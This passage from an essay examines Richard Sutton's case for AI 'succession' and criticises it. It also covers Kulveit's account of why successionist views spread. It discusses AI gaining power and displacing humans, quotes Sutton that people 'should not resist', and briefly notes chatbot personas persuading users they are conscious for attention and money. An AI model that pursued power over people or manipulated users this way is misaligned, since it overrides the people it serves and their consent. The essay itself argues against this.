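3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable, which is too strong. If each of the four claims is 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

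The last claim is the most doubtful. The most intelligent people rarely rule, because power also depends on law, money, numbers and who gained power first. Sutton could answer that the gap between people and superintelligence would be much wider than the gaps among people, and closer to the gap between chimpanzees and people. But people start with advantages that chimpanzees never had over humans, because people build the AI systems, own the land they run on and write the laws that govern them. The forecast depends on how long these advantages last.

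Sutton acknowledges that succession could turn out well or badly, but encourages people to think positively about it. He regards designed intelligence as a triumph of people's efforts, over thousands of years, to understand their own minds. He argues that it is the fourth great stage from "the point of view of the universe", after the formation of stars, the formation of planets and the origin of life. He adds that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them.

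Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a blunter statement from Sutton, that AIs might "displace us from existence" but "we should not resist" succession. The obvious objection is that this leaves out the people who are displaced. They want to go on living and hope their children will have a future, while the universe has no point of view and cannot be pleased by the result. Calling AIs our children also does not establish that they would treat anyone well. Patel objected to this appeal to kinship by saying that Nazis were human, but people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

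Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state. He also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want different futures and this leads to conflict. These are fair warnings against assuming that people now run the world well or share power equally. But his objection about aggression applies at least as much to AI succession, because a company that builds AI to displace humanity imposes its preferred future on billions of people who never agreed to it.

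He seems to accept part of this, because he says later in the interview that change should be voluntary. If applied strictly, that condition would rule out most routes to succession, since a single family that wanted to stay in charge of its own life could refuse. It is also hard to reconcile with telling people not to resist.

The idea that information is valuable in itself runs into a different difficulty, which Sherwin illustrates with strings of 14 letters. The usual measure of how much information a string could carry is its entropy,

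*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the string made up of letter *i*. For "hellohowareyou", *H* is 2.11. For the same letters in a meaningless order, it is also 2.11. The first string is informative only because someone can read English. If the persistence of information were enough, a planet covered with unread hard drives would be as good as one full of people talking to each other.

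Intelligence is a better candidate, but it has a similar problem if machines can be intelligent without experiencing anything. A galaxy run by machines that felt nothing might contain nobody whose life went well. The succession view is strongest if AIs would be conscious and have good lives. Their lives would then matter, and a future with many of them could contain a great deal of value. Even so, the happiness of AIs would not compensate the people they had displaced, because those people would receive none of it.

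If nobody were killed or forced out, and people freely chose over several centuries to raise AIs instead of children, the objection about the people replaced would be much weaker. The last humans would have lived as they wished. Whether their choice was free would depend on how much AI had shaped those wishes.

*“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, by Torres (2026), who is a critic of both camps, distinguishes two groups that welcome a future without biological humans. One wants AI to take humanity's place, and the other wants people to transform themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Both would give up the human genome, but the second hopes to keep the people, which works only if an upload is the same person and not a copy. Either way, people who wanted to stay biological could lose their place.

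Public statements do not always make clear which future the speaker means. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans. The metaphor is less definite, because a computer usually keeps its bootloader and runs it again at the next start. In the terms used for carriers, a bootloader is retained but no longer in charge.

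### Why the succession view spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) argues that such views have an advantage in spreading, whether or not they are true, because they relieve a conflict between people's feelings and what they know about the risks of AI. Most people who build powerful AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, and extinction is frightening. People also like to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

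The succession view is very reassuring, because if AI is humanity's rightful heir, the people building it are heroes and the future will be good. Kulveit thinks people assemble this view from ideas already in circulation, such as disgust at human cruelty, concern for minds unlike our own and belief in inevitable progress. AI systems may spread it too. Chatbot personas that persuade users they are conscious can win attention and money, which helps those personas spread.

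Kulveit expects the conflict to be strongest among people closest to AI development, so if this account is right, the succession view should be more common among them than among equally well-informed outsiders. A survey could test this, but Kulveit gives only quotations. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo writes that many people there see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. That loosely fits the prediction, but the employee Teslo quotes was resigned to that outcome and didn't welcome it.

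Kulveit believes the succession view is false and dangerous, but he says that his account of why it spreads does not address whether it is true. A comforting view can still be correct. The spread of fear about AI could be explained in a similar way, since alarming ideas attract attention and people enjoy knowing about a danger that others have missed, but that explanation would not show that AI is safe. If Kulveit is right about the psychology, AI developers would be drawn to the succession view even if it were false, so its popularity among them is poor evidence for it, but Sutton's arguments still need to be answered separately.

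In an appendix, Kulveit gives some reasons against handing the future over to AI. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery. People also understand consciousness and value too poorly to make an irreversible decision. He allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to AI, but argues that people should first find out how wise they can become.
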